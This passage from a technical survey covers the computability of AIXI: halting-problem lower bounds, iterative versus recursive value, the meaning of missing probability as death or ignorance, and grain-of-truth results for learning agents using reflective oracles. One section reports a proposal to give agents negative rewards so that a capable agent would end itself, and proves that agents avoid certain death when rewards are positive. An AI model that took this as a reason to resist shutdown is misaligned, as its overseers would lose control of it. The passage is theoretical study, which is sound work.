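If program n halts, β is worth 1 in ν and α is worth 1/2, which gives β a lead of 4/5 × 1/2 = 0.4. All values lie between 0 and 1, so ξ can reduce this lead by at most 0.2, and β is better by at least 0.2. If program n runs forever, α is worth 1/2 in ν and β is worth 0, so α is likewise better by at least 0.2. Leike and Hutter get a margin of 1/8 because they don't rescale the weights to add up to 1.

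Both margins are larger than 1/9. An agent that is always within ε = 1/9 of the best value must therefore choose β exactly when program n halts. This also holds for a fixed lifetime, because the lifetime can end with the next step, and the reward at that step is enough to separate the two actions.

An agent of this kind makes only one choice in its life, about one program, so solving the halting problem means looking up what its policy prescribes after many different histories.

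The result also depends on a machine that gives most of the weight to an artificial environment. Leike considers some machines used in similar proofs unnatural, but it is a long-standing open question which machines count as natural. Leike and Hutter leave open whether the lower bound holds for every universal machine.

### Fixed lifetimes and endless futures compared

Both lower bounds apply to an agent with only one step left, and the upper bounds for fixed lifetimes also hold for endless discounted futures. With recursive value, the proved bounds are therefore the same for both horizons, and the 2018 article no longer lists them separately for each.

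For near-optimal AIXI with computable discount weights, cutting off the future at the effective horizon leaves a finite problem. Like the endless problem, it is limit computable but not computable in general.

Some differences between the horizons remain for agents that know their environment. If a program can write out all rewards and probabilities as exact fractions, it can compute an exactly optimal policy for any fixed lifetime, because it can compare exact sums and recognise ties. In the endless race game, the rewards and probabilities are just as simple, but no program can compute an exactly optimal policy. The table doesn't show this difference because it covers all computable environments, including those whose probabilities a program can only approximate.

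For exact AIXI, the upper and lower bounds are far apart, so its true level could still depend on the horizon.

### Three versions of the results

The bounds for recursive value have stayed the same since 2015, but the presentation has changed. The 2015 paper uses iterative value as its standard definition and introduces recursive value to fix its problems. It proves the upper bounds for recursive AIXI and states that the lower bounds follow by analogous proofs.

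Leike's 2016 thesis makes recursive value the standard and writes out these proofs. The 2018 article, whose manuscript dates from July 2017, does the same and calls recursive value "arguably the correct one". It also corrects a problem Daniel Filan found in the definition of the environment class and another Manlio Valenti found in a proof about iterative value. V stands for iterative value in 2015 and for recursive value in the later texts, which can confuse readers who compare the versions.

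According to the thesis and the article, the upper bounds for AIXI also depend on the exact definition of its environments. In AIXI's class, a program can approximate the probability of a whole sequence of percepts from below. If the definition instead required this for the probability of each next percept, the upper bounds for any single environment would stay the same. But a program could no longer approximate the mixture of all these environments from below, and the proof for AIXI relies on that approximation.

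### Is exact AIXI limit computable?

The abstract of Leike and Hutter's journal article (*Theoretical Computer Science*, March 2018) states that AIXI is not limit computable, but none of the article's theorems proves this for recursive value. The argument from the adversarial environment proves only that AIXI isn't computable. The lower bound based on the halting problem doesn't rule out limit computability either, because the halting problem is limit computable.

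The theorem that supports the abstract's claim is about iterative AIXI with an endless discounted future, and it holds for some universal machines. The claim matched this theorem in 2015, when iterative value was the standard definition, and it remained in the abstract after the definition was changed.

The article contains a stronger lower bound for recursive value, but it applies to an agent that knows a specially constructed environment, not to AIXI. There, random observations first select a program p, and the agent then chooses between two actions. Action β gives a reward of 1 at every later step. Action α gives the same rewards if p halts on a hidden, randomly chosen input, and otherwise nothing follows. The two actions are equally good exactly when p halts on every input, so an agent that breaks ties in favour of α chooses α in exactly those cases. Its policy therefore decides whether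 p halts on every input, a Π⁰₂ question that no limit computable policy can decide for every p.

This result depends on how the agent breaks ties. An agent that breaks them in favour of β can always choose β, which is also optimal and trivial to compute.

The proof doesn't carry over to AIXI, because the universal mixture contains many other environments in which α and β may have different values, and even a tiny difference would break the tie. In the proof with ε = 1/9, the margin between the two actions is large enough to outweigh the other environments.

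Exact AIXI with recursive value could therefore be limit computable, at least for some universal machines, if ties occurred after only finitely many histories. A program could store the right actions for those histories in a table, and for all other histories its estimates would eventually settle on the best action. Leike and Hutter list as open questions whether some universal mixture leads to only finitely many ties and whether some mixture leads to infinitely many, but only for iterative AIXI.

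## Environments that may end, 2015 to 2026

With recursive value, AIXI has the same proven bounds for a fixed lifetime and for an endless discounted future. With iterative value, which Hutter used for the endless future in his 2005 book, the endless future is harder. The two definitions give different results only if the environment may end, that is, stop producing percepts. AIXI's class contains such environments because its members are semimeasures.

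### Two ways to count rewards before an ending

Let ν(e₁…eₖ) be the probability of the first k percepts, given the actions that a policy takes. At the start of the agent's life, the policy's iterative value is

lim(m→∞) Σ(e₁…eₘ) (γ₁r₁ + … + γₘrₘ) × ν(e₁…eₘ) / Γ₁,

and its recursive value is

lim(m→∞) [Σ(e₁) γ₁r₁ × ν(e₁) + … + Σ(e₁…eₘ) γₘrₘ × ν(e₁…eₘ)] / Γ₁.

The iterative formula multiplies the whole sum of rewards by the probability of all m percepts, so a future that ends before step m contributes nothing. As m grows, only futures that never end still count. The recursive formula multiplies each reward by the probability of the percepts up to that reward, so rewards received before an ending keep their full weight.

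Leike and Hutter show the difference between recursive and iterative values with a choice between two actions. Action α gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. Action β gives a reward of, say, 0.001, and the environment continues forever but gives no further reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first step carries 1% of the total weight, so α has a recursive value of 0.01 and β has one of 0.00001. The iterative value of β is also 0.00001, but that of α is 0, because no future that begins with α lasts beyond the first step. The iterative agent therefore chooses β and gets a thousandth of the reward that α would have given. The reward for β can be made arbitrarily small, and so can this fraction.

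AIXI's original formula for a fixed lifetime has the same property, because its last sum covers only programs that produce every percept up to step m. With a lifetime of two steps or more, an agent that follows this formula also prefers β.

In other cases, the agent cannot use iterative value to choose between policies. Suppose the environment has a 1% chance of ending at every step, whatever the agent does. It then has about a 37% chance of lasting 100 steps and about a 0.004% chance of lasting 1,000. Its chance of lasting forever is 0, so every policy has an iterative value of 0.

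Leike and Hutter explain the iterative definition of value as a natural adaptation of minimax, which scores complete games. The iterative definition causes no problems in environments that never end, because there it gives the same value as the recursive definition. They prefer the recursive definition because it measures expected reward correctly and is easier to compute. They don't take a position on whether an agent should expect its environment to end.

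### How a distant ending raises the level

The table gives Leike and Hutter's 2015 bounds for AIXI with iterative value.

| Horizon | Exactly optimal | Optimal up to ε |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | Δ⁰₃, Σ⁰₁-hard | Δ⁰₂, Σ⁰₁-hard |
| Endless, discounted | Δ⁰₄, Π⁰₂-hard | Δ⁰₃, Π⁰₂-hard |

The bounds for a fixed lifetime are the same as with recursive value. For an endless future, the upper bounds are one level higher.

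With recursive value, looking further ahead can only add rewards, but with iterative value it can also reveal endings, which remove rewards that the program has already counted. A high estimate at depth 1,000 therefore proves nothing about the limit. To prove that the limit is at least q, one has to show that for every depth, some greater depth gives a value of q or nearly q. This puts a "for all" in front of the "there exists", which moves the question from Σ⁰₁ to Π⁰₂.

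Cutting off the future at the effective horizon doesn't help, because an ending after the cut can reduce the value to 0, even though rewards after the cut can add only a little to it.

Leike and Hutter prove that the higher level is unavoidable for some universal machines. They modify the environment from their proof about the halting problem, in which the agent reads a number n and then chooses between two actions. Action α still gives a reward of 1/2 forever. After action β, the environment runs program n on the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives a reward of 1 each time the program halts. If program n runs forever on some input, the next percept never comes.

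If program n halts on every input, β has an iterative value of 1. If it fails to halt only on the millionth input, β gives a reward of 1 for 999,999 steps, but its iterative value is 0. So the better action depends on whether program n halts on every input, which is a Π⁰₂ question. As in the earlier proof, a universal mixture can give this environment so much weight that every agent within 1/9 of the best value has to answer the question correctly, and so no such agent is limit computable.

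With recursive value and a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that knows this environment only has to find out whether program n halts on each of the first 69 inputs. If n halts on all of them, β has a value greater than 1/2 even if the environment ends immediately afterwards.

The endless horizon therefore makes a proven difference for near-optimal agents with iterative value. Such an agent is limit computable for every universal machine if its lifetime is fixed, but if its future is endless, there are machines for which it is not. Discounting normally lets an agent ignore the distant future, but here an ending at any distance cancels everything before it, much as the halting of p does in the halting game with long-run average reward.

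An agent that knows its environment may have to answer an even harder question to be exactly optimal. In another construction by Leike and Hutter, the environment draws a hidden number i at random. Action α gives 0 forever. Action β gives a reward of 1 at each step t as long as program n halts on the pair (i, t), and otherwise the environment ends. The iterative value of β is positive exactly when there is some i for which program n halts on (i, t) for every t. An optimal agent that breaks ties in favour of α therefore answers a Σ⁰₃ question, one level above Π⁰₂.

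The same difficulty appears in prediction without actions. Leike and Hutter discuss a variant of the Solomonoff prior, which they credit to Péter Gács, that counts only programs whose output never ends. For some universal machines, neither this variant nor its next-symbol probabilities are limit computable, whereas the Solomonoff prior's next-symbol probabilities always are. So the extra level comes from having to know whether something will continue forever.

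### Missing probability as death

The appropriate definition of value depends on what the missing probability means. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret it as the probability that the agent dies. Without a new percept, the agent has no new history to respond to and can't act again. If the probabilities of the possible next percepts add up to 0.9, the agent has a 10% chance of dying at this step.

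They prove that this is equivalent to a description without missing probability, in which an extra percept with reward 0 gets the missing 10% and repeats forever once it occurs. Every policy keeps its recursive value because the added percepts contribute only zeros to the sum. Iterative value doesn't fit this description, since an agent that enters the zero-reward state keeps its earlier rewards.

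A reward of 0 for death is harmless if 0 is the lowest possible reward, but it means that adding a constant to every other reward can change the agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent knows its environment and can either stay alive for a reward of 0.5 per step or end the interaction immediately. Staying alive is worth 0.5 and ending is worth 0. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, staying alive is worth −0.5 while ending is still worth 0, so the agent now chooses death. In an environment that can't end, the same subtraction would lower all values by 1 and leave the agent's choices unchanged.

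Martin and colleagues prove in general that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain immediate death if rewards are non-negative and some other action has a positive value, and that it seeks death if rewards are negative. They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safeguard, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself further. They add that a suicidal agent would also be a safety risk.

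An agent that has to learn its environment can underestimate its risk of dying, because it never observes its own death. Suppose it starts by giving equal weight to two environments that produce the same percepts. One ends with probability 10% at every step and the other never ends. At first the agent estimates its risk at 5% per step. Each step it survives multiplies the relative weight of the dangerous environment by 0.9. After 44 steps, that environment has less than 1% of the total weight, and the agent estimates its risk at less than 0.1% per step, even if it is in the dangerous environment and the true risk is still 10%.

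Martin and colleagues show that as long as AIXI survives, its estimated risk of dying at the next step tends to zero in every computable environment, whatever the true risk is. The result covers only the actions that AIXI takes. If one action is safe and another is jumping off a cliff, AIXI may always choose the safe one and go on believing that the jump would kill it.

### Missing probability as ignorance

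*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* questions whether the missing probability has much to do with death. No program can filter out the environments that may end, so the universal mixture includes them. The paper finds no strong argument that the resulting missing probability matches an agent's actual risk of dying, and suggests it may instead show that some of the mixture's programs have stopped making predictions.

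On this reading, the mixture is consistent with a range of probability distributions. If it gives 60% to a next symbol of 0 and 30% to a 1, the other 10% could belong to either symbol, so the true probability of a 0 could be anything from 60% to 70%. In the theory of imprecise probability, the set of all distributions that fit is called a credal set.

To choose an action, the agent needs a single value for each policy. The paper uses the Choquet integral, which for a non-negative utility u is

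∫₀^∞ ν(u ≥ b) db.

The formula adds up, over all levels b, the probability that ν guarantees for a utility of at least b. The result is the usual expected value when ν is an ordinary probability measure, and the lowest expected value over all distributions in the credal set when ν is a semimeasure of the kind the paper considers.

Suppose the symbol 0 in the example has a utility of 1 and the symbol 1 has a utility of 0.5. A utility of at least 0.5 is certain, since both symbols give at least that much. A utility above 0.5 has a guaranteed probability of only 0.6. The Choquet integral is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, which is also the expected value if the whole missing 10% goes to the symbol 1. If the missing 10% means death with a utility of 0, the expected value is 0.75. Rescaling the two probabilities to add up to 1 gives an expected value of about 0.83.

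For AIXI with non-negative rewards that include 0, the Choquet integral of the discounted reward equals the recursive value. This is because the worst possible continuation after any history is a reward of 0 forever, which has the same value as death. The death reading and the worst-case reading therefore lead to the same behaviour in the standard setting, and Leike and Hutter's bounds for recursive value apply to both.

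The two readings of the missing probability, as death or as ignorance, can disagree if every possible reward is positive. In one of the paper's examples, action 1 gives a reward of 1, and action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the agent receives it. Rewards at successive steps are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. Always taking action 2 is worth only 2/3 under the death reading. Under the ignorance reading, the worst continuation still gives a reward of 1 per step. The paper notes that this raises the value of action 2, and a short calculation gives 4/3. Choosing between these two policies, an agent would therefore always take action 1 under the death reading and action 2 under the ignorance reading.

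The paper acknowledges that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. It suggests that a well-founded way of rescaling the probabilities might be better, but identifies no canonical one.

### Goals other than reward

The same paper replaces the sum of rewards with a more general utility function, which assigns a number to every possible history. If the missing probability represents the chance of death, this includes histories that stop after finitely many steps. If it represents ignorance, the agent only needs utilities for endless histories.

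The utility function has to be continuous, which means that if two histories agree for long enough, their utilities must be close. Since there are finitely many actions and percepts, a continuous utility on endless histories also has a kind of effective horizon. For every tolerance, there is a number of steps after which nothing that happens can change the utility by more than the tolerance.

The paper proves that every continuous utility function has an optimal policy. Discounted reward is continuous, but the long-run average isn't, because no finite beginning of a history limits what the average will be. The utility in the lazy agent's undiscounted game isn't continuous either, and that game has no best policy.

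The definition also helps explain the trouble with iterative value. One can write iterative value as the expectation of a utility that equals the discounted reward for endless histories and 0 for those that end. This utility isn't continuous, because a history that ends after a billion steps can agree with an endless one for all of those steps and still have a utility of 0.

The paper proves that if the utility is non-negative, continuous and lower semicomputable, then the best value achievable at the start of the agent's life, defined as a Choquet integral, is also lower semicomputable in AIXI's environments. A program can assign each finite history the lowest utility that any of its continuations could have. As the history gets longer, it has fewer possible continuations, so this lowest utility never falls. Recursive value is also lower semicomputable.

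If endings mean death and rewards can be negative, the value is in general no longer lower semicomputable, because the utility at death is no longer the lowest that could follow. For example, an agent that dies with a total reward of −3 keeps that total, but if it had lived, the total could have fallen further.

The result doesn't improve the bounds for AIXI's policy, because Leike and Hutter's proof needs only limit computable values.

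### A mixture without endings

If the mixture contained only environments that never end, there would be no need to decide what an ending means. For prediction, the natural candidate is a mixture of all computable measures, which are computable probability assignments where the probabilities of a sequence's one-symbol extensions always add up to the probability of the sequence. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, notes that Solomonoff proposed this mixture in 1964 as one of several models and knew that it wasn't computable.

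If a computable measure generates the data, the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. Sterkenburg also gives a guarantee that holds for every sequence. A predictor's loss at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the symbol that occurred. If a computable predictor has weight w in the mixture, the mixture's total loss exceeds that predictor's by at most log(1/w). For a weight of 1/1,024, the excess is at most 10 bits, however long the sequence is.

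No program can list all computable measures and nothing else, so Hutter and Muchnik, in *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences*, start from a list of all lower semicomputable semimeasures. They keep only the entries that are measures and give entry number i the weight i^(−6) × 2^(−i). They conjecture that the resulting mixture, D, isn't even limit computable.

For a standard list, the definition of D seems to confirm that D is not limit computable. Each weight is larger than all later weights together, so the total weight of D determines exactly which entries are measures. If D were limit computable, a machine with a halting oracle could decide which entries are measures. But that is as hard as deciding which programs halt on every input, which such a machine cannot do. This argument is an inference from the definition, not a result in the paper, and it doesn't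 cover the version of D that Hutter and Muchnik rescale to a total of 1.

Other weights make a limit computable mixture possible, according to a construction from August 2026 that has not been peer reviewed. It replaces each program that doesn't compute a measure with a computable measure, instead of removing the program.

1. Put all requests of the form "give the probability of string x to precision n" in a fixed order. At stage t, run the program on these requests in that order, with a time limit that grows with t. Stop at the first request that the program doesn't answer in time.
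2. Treat each answer as an interval that must contain the probability. Check that the intervals for each string shrink as required and that some measure fits all the answers so far. If a check fails, ignore that answer and everything after it, at this stage and all later ones.
3. Choose one measure that fits the accepted answers, by giving as much probability as possible to strings that come early in alphabetical order.
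4. Move on to the next stage and repeat.

If the program computes a measure, it eventually answers every request, and the chosen measures converge to the one it computes. Otherwise, it fails a check or never answers some request, so only finitely many of its answers count and the construction settles on a fixed computable measure. For example, a program might put the probability of a first 0 between 0.4 and 0.6 and never answer again. The construction would then give probability 0.6 to an endless string of zeros and 0.4 to a 1 followed by endless zeros.

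The fixed order matters because if the construction skipped a request that the program never answers and went on to later ones, it could collect infinitely many answers that still didn't determine a measure, and its choice might not be computable.

The last step is to add up the resulting measures with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The sum includes every computable measure and nothing else, and is itself a measure. A program can approximate the sum in the limit by running more stages of more programs. It can't determine how close the approximation is, because a program that seems stuck may still produce output.

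This mixture differs from D because a measure can appear in it many times, including as a replacement for programs that failed, and each copy adds to the measure's weight. The construction therefore doesn't refute the conjecture about D. The new mixture and the Solomonoff prior both give limit computable probabilities for the next symbol, but on some infinite sequences the prior's total loss is lower by an amount that grows without limit.

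### What this would mean for an agent

The construction applies to sequences, which don't react to actions. The rest of this argument is an unproven inference about a version for interactive environments. Each program would have to give the probability of every percept after every history and action, and the checks would also have to reject programs whose percepts depend on future actions. Each stage would still involve finitely many conditions on finitely many histories, so the other steps should carry over.

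An agent could then use this mixture in place of AIXI's universal mixture. None of the environments in the mixture would end, so iterative and recursive value would agree, and there would be no missing probability to interpret. With computable discount weights, the agent could cut off the future at the effective horizon, leaving a finite calculation with limit computable probabilities. Near-optimal play would be limit computable, and exactly optimal play would be at Δ⁰₃ or below because of possible ties. AIXI has the same upper bounds with recursive value.

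Exact optimality would remain uncomputable. Any computable version of AIXI performs badly in some computable environment that never ends, and the new class would include that environment too.

The agent could still take death into account if a program can calculate its probability, because death can be modelled as the zero-reward state of Martin and colleagues, which never ends. The agent could no longer consider environments where a program can approximate the probability of an ending only from above. Leike and Hutter use such an environment to show that computing near-optimal AIXI can be as hard as solving the halting problem, so their lower bound would need a new proof.

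## Endless games against other learning agents, 2016 to 2025

In Hutter's account of chess, the opponent is a fixed program, which AIXI can learn to predict. But an opponent may itself learn and plan, taking into account that AIXI is doing the same. If such an opponent is as powerful as AIXI, the guarantees for AIXI's predictions no longer apply.

### Why AIXI may fail to predict another AIXI

Solomonoff's convergence theorem assumes that the mixture contains the true environment, which for a player in a two-player game consists of the rules and the other player. When the other player is a second AIXI, this environment lies outside AIXI's class. Otherwise, a program could approximate the probabilities of the second AIXI's actions from below. AIXI is deterministic, so after any history one action has probability 1 and the others have probability 0. The program could therefore compute AIXI's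 action by waiting until one estimate rose above one half, which is impossible because AIXI is incomputable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* reaches the same conclusion and notes that the universal mixture's predictions then need not converge to the truth.

The circularity arises even in a game with a single round. In matching pennies, two players choose heads or tails at the same time. Player 1 wins if the choices match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Each player wants to predict a choice that depends on the other's prediction. If each runs a program that simulates the other, neither program ever finishes. When the game repeats endlessly, the players can also learn from experience, which raises the question of whether their predictions ever become accurate.

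### The grain of truth problem

In 1993, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that learning leads to an equilibrium in certain endless games. A policy is a best reply if no other policy would earn more against the policies that the other players actually use. The players are in a Nash equilibrium if each player's policy is a best reply to the others', and in an ε-Nash equilibrium if no player could gain more than ε by switching policies.

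Kalai and Lehrer's theorem concerns players who repeat the same game forever. They know their own payoffs, see everyone's past actions and maximise their expected discounted reward, given a prior over the other players' policies. The theorem requires a "grain of truth", which the players have if their priors give positive probability to the policies that the others actually follow. Play then eventually becomes almost indistinguishable from play in an ε-Nash equilibrium, for any ε above zero.

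The last condition is hard to meet because the other players' policies depend on their own priors. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of policies that also contains the best policies for players who are uncertain which of them they face.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small class of policies that works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the players earn, say, 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other earns 0. Every policy cooperates until a certain round, which may never come, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. Whatever weights a player gives these policies, the best policy is also in the class. Two such players end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

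Adding tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, breaks this property. After both players defect, a patient player who suspects the opponent plays tit for tat may want to cooperate once to restart cooperation. No policy in the enlarged class would do this.

Matching pennies shows why larger classes cause problems. Suppose both players follow deterministic policies, learn to predict each other perfectly and act on their predictions. Player 1 would then match every time and player 2 would mismatch every time, which is impossible. In the only equilibrium of a single round, both players choose heads with probability 1/2. But a player who maximises expected reward is willing to flip a coin only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected value.

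Adding the missing policies to a class may not repair it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that adding player 1's policy to the class that player 2 considers changes player 2's beliefs, and so may change player 2's best policy. The new policy may be missing from the class that player 1 considers, and adding it there can change player 1's policy in turn. Including all policies from the start doesn't work, because there are uncountably many and a prior can give positive weight to only countably many.

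### How a reflective oracle works

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, introduced a device that lets players reason about each other without endless simulation. A query to a reflective oracle consists of a program T, an input x and a fraction p, and asks whether T outputs 1 on x with a probability greater than p. T may flip coins, and it may also query the same oracle. In the version of Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, where programs output 0 or 1, the oracle follows three rules:

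1. If T outputs 1 with a probability greater than p, the oracle returns 1.
2. If T outputs 0 with a probability greater than 1 − p, the oracle returns 0.
3. In all other cases, the oracle may return either answer and may choose at random.

The third rule avoids the paradox that proves no program can solve the halting problem. Suppose T queries the oracle on whether T itself outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always returned 1, T would always output 0, so the oracle should have returned 0. If the oracle always returned 0, T would always output 1, so the oracle should have returned 1. But if the oracle returns each answer half the time, T outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the third rule applies and the random answer is correct.

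The paradox returns if a program can calculate the oracle's probabilities instead of querying it. T could then work out that the oracle returns 1 half the time, and respond with a definite output. The oracle would then have to give a definite answer, and T could be written to contradict that answer. A reflective oracle is therefore not computable.

A player can find out how likely an opponent is to take an action by repeatedly halving the range of possible probabilities. Ten queries narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width. The player never has to run the opponent's program, so the infinite regress doesn't arise.

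The oracle also handles programs that may never produce an output. If T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the first two rules determine the oracle's answers only for p below 0.3 and above 0.5. Its answers for p in between divide the missing 0.2 between the two outputs. An environment completed in this way never ends, so iterative and recursive value agree. Because the rules leave this division open, a reflective oracle needn't reveal whether a program halts. If a program outputs 1 when it halts and nothing otherwise, the oracle may return 1 in both cases.

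The first proof that reflective oracles exist gave no method for constructing one. Leike and colleagues found a program that approximates one in the limit. The program puts all possible queries in a fixed order and searches for tables of answers:

1. At level k, a table lists the probability of returning 1 for each of the first k queries, as a multiple of 2^(−k). At level 2, for example, there are five possible values for each of two queries, so there are 25 tables.
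2. The program runs each T in these queries for at most k steps, using the table whenever T queries the oracle. If the results show that the table breaks the first or second rule, the program rejects it.
3. If the table passes, the program looks for one at level k + 1 that passes too and changes the earlier answers by at most 2^(−k−1). If there is none, it goes back and tries another table at a lower level.

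There are finitely many tables at each level, and the existence of a reflective oracle guarantees that some sequence of tables continues forever. The program therefore returns to each level only finitely many times, so its answers eventually stop changing. No program can determine which branches will continue forever, which is also the difficulty for the defender who has to climb an infinite tree without reaching a dead end.

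### Best replies with a shared oracle

Leike and colleagues consider all environments that a program can describe using coin flips and a reflective oracle. The oracle fills in any missing probability. This class includes every computable environment that never ends. It also contains a mixture that gives positive weight to every environment in the class.

To choose between two actions, an agent can use a program that outputs 1 with probability

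(value of the first action − value of the second action + 1) / 2.

If the actions have values 0.6 and 0.5, this probability is 0.55. The agent queries the oracle on whether it is greater than 1/2, gets the answer 1 and takes the first action. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random, but then either action is optimal.

Just as for an agent that knows a computable environment, the endless future adds no further difficulty if a program can compute the remaining discount weight at every step. If the oracle is limit computable, so are the action probabilities of an exactly optimal agent. Limit computability is one level below the best proven upper bound for exact AIXI, although this agent has a different class of environments and may randomise when actions tie.

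An environment in this class can contain other agents that use the same oracle, including agents with mixtures over the whole class, so the class solves the grain of truth problem. Leike and colleagues prove that if all players know the game and each other's policies, there are policies that are exact best replies to each other after every history, even histories that never occur in play. Solving the game in this case means finding such a set of policies, which is called a subgame-perfect equilibrium. For computable games, these policies are limit computable.

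### Unknown games and Thompson sampling

A grain of truth isn't enough if the players don't know the game. Leike and colleagues show this with two Bayesian players in repeated matching pennies who don't know the rules or that they have an opponent. Player 1 repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, and player 2 always plays heads, so player 1 wins two thirds of the rounds. Player 1 could win every round by always playing heads, and player 2 could win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads.

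Neither player switches if their priors are dogmatic, that is, if they give a very high probability to environments where any deviation from the current policy leads to a reward of 0 forever. Under such priors, even winning one third of the rounds is better than deviating. The players never deviate, so they never learn that deviating wouldn't have this effect. Both priors include the true environment, and both policies are optimal given the priors, but play doesn't approach an equilibrium.

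Thompson sampling avoids this trap by exploring more. The agent draws an environment at random, with probabilities equal to the current weights, and follows that environment's best policy for an effective horizon. It then updates the weights and draws again. The tolerance that defines the effective horizon must shrink towards zero over time.

In the earlier example with actions L and R, the agent with a discount factor of 0.6 never tries R. A Thompson sampling agent with the same weights has a one-in-three chance at each draw of choosing the environment in which R is better. If it does, it plays R and finds out whether R is better. The chance that it still hasn't tried R after ten draws is (2/3)^10, or about 1.7%. If the better environment had a weight of one in a million, the agent would take about a million draws on average to try R for the first time.

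With Thompson sampling, the expected gap between the agent's value and the best achievable value tends to zero in every environment of the class. Leike and colleagues apply this to games with several players. Their theorem requires that

- a program with the reflective oracle can describe the game,
- all players' policies are computable with the same oracle, and
- each policy has a vanishing expected gap in every environment of the class.

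Then, for any ε above zero, the probability that each player's policy is within ε of a best reply tends to 1. The proof is short because, for each player, the game and the other players together form an environment in the class, so the single-agent result applies. Limit computable policies with this property exist for computable games. Leike gives the full proofs for several players in his thesis.

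Here, solving the game means converging towards an approximate equilibrium. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes. It also covers only histories that occur in play, since players can't learn how others would respond in situations that never arise. As with asymptotic optimality for a single agent, the result can hold even if a player makes irreversible mistakes.

### Known games and the impossibility results

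*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) fills gaps in the 2016 work, which Leike and Taylor also co-authored. The 2016 paper stated that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to Bayesian players with a reflective oracle, but did not construct the necessary class of policies. The 2025 paper constructs that class and a mixture that gives positive weight to every policy in it.

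Each player uses this mixture to predict every opponent, and plays the best reply to those predictions. The best reply is also in the class, so every player has a grain of truth. In any computable, endlessly repeated game with known payoffs, play then comes arbitrarily close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium, with probability 1. The players don't need Thompson sampling or to know that their opponents are Bayesian, although the 2016 paper had said that they did. In matching pennies with a discount factor close to 0, they end up choosing heads and tails with nearly equal probability.

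For unknown games, the 2025 paper keeps the theorem on Thompson sampling but requires that a program can calculate the prior's weights to any precision and that they add up to 1. Solomonoff's weights add up to less than 1, so a random draw could fail to select any environment. The game can consist of repeated rounds or be a single game without end. The new version also allows more than two actions and different sets of actions for different players.

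These results seem to conflict with earlier proofs that rational players can't learn to predict each other. John Nachbar had shown that for many repeated games, no class of policies can meet four conditions at once:

- The players learn to predict each other.
- The class still contains a policy after simple changes, such as renaming its actions.
- The class always contains a reply within ε of the best.
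- For every randomising policy in the class, there is a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the first gives more than some fixed probability.

Wyeth and colleagues' class fails the last condition. It contains a contrarian policy that, at step t, uses the oracle to find what program number t would do and then does the opposite. Every deterministic policy in the class appears in the list of programs, so at some step the contrarian policy takes an action that the deterministic one would not take.

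Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued that if one adds a small random real number to each payoff, two actions almost never have exactly equal values, so rational players don't randomise. They concluded that such players can't both predict each other in matching pennies. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their setting doesn't allow arbitrary real numbers as payoffs. The oracle's treatment of programs that don't halt also affects the exact values of actions, and can make two of them exactly equal.

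The assumption that all players share one reflective oracle is harder to defend. There are many reflective oracles, and different ones can lead to different classes of policies, so a player with another oracle could follow a policy outside the class that the others consider. Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption hard to justify in general, but suggest that it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

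### Agents that predict their own actions

The players described so far treat their own policy as separate from the world. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* instead use a mixture over "universes", each of which describes the agent and its environment together. Such an agent predicts both its own actions and its percepts, and learns from both. If it believes another player may be a copy of itself, its own choice is evidence about what that player will do.

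The paper illustrates this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two identical agents that maximize only the current round's payoff. With the payoffs above, cooperating is better once an agent assigns a probability above 1/2 to facing a copy of itself. Suppose each agent initially assigns 10% probability to facing a copy and 90% to facing an opponent drawn independently from the same prior over policies. Both begin by defecting. Each round in which they make the same choice raises the probability they assign to facing a copy.

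The prior over policies determines how fast the probability of facing a copy rises. If policies that defect in the first three rounds against a defector have a total weight of 1/8, the probability is about 47% after three rounds. If the policies that also defect in the fourth round have a total weight of 1/16, it rises to 64% after four, so the agents defect four times and cooperate from the fifth round on. But if the policy of always defecting has a weight of 1/5, the probability never exceeds about 36%, and the agents defect forever.

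Whether this cooperation is rational is disputed. Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does, and one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. Causal decision theory, which evaluates actions only by their effects, therefore recommends defecting even against a known copy. The paper uses evidential decision theory, which also counts what an action reveals about the world. It defends this choice on the grounds that the theory makes new forms of cooperation possible and fits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities.

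In this framework, solving the game means reaching a "subjective embedded equilibrium". Each agent's policy is the best one given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions relate to other agents' actions, and nothing in play contradicts these beliefs. Both permanent cooperation and permanent defection can qualify, so the outcome may depend on the prior. The paper proves that agents in infinitely repeated games approach such an equilibrium if their mixture includes the true universe and never rules out any history or action. If an agent's beliefs about itself and about others are independent, the result reduces to Kalai and Lehrer's theorem.

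An ordinary Solomonoff prior over universes doesn't meet the first condition, because the resulting agent's behaviour lies outside the class. The paper solves this by extending reflective oracles to universes. It also proves that an alternative exists, the "reflective universal inductor", a predictor that can consistently predict universes whose agents use it.

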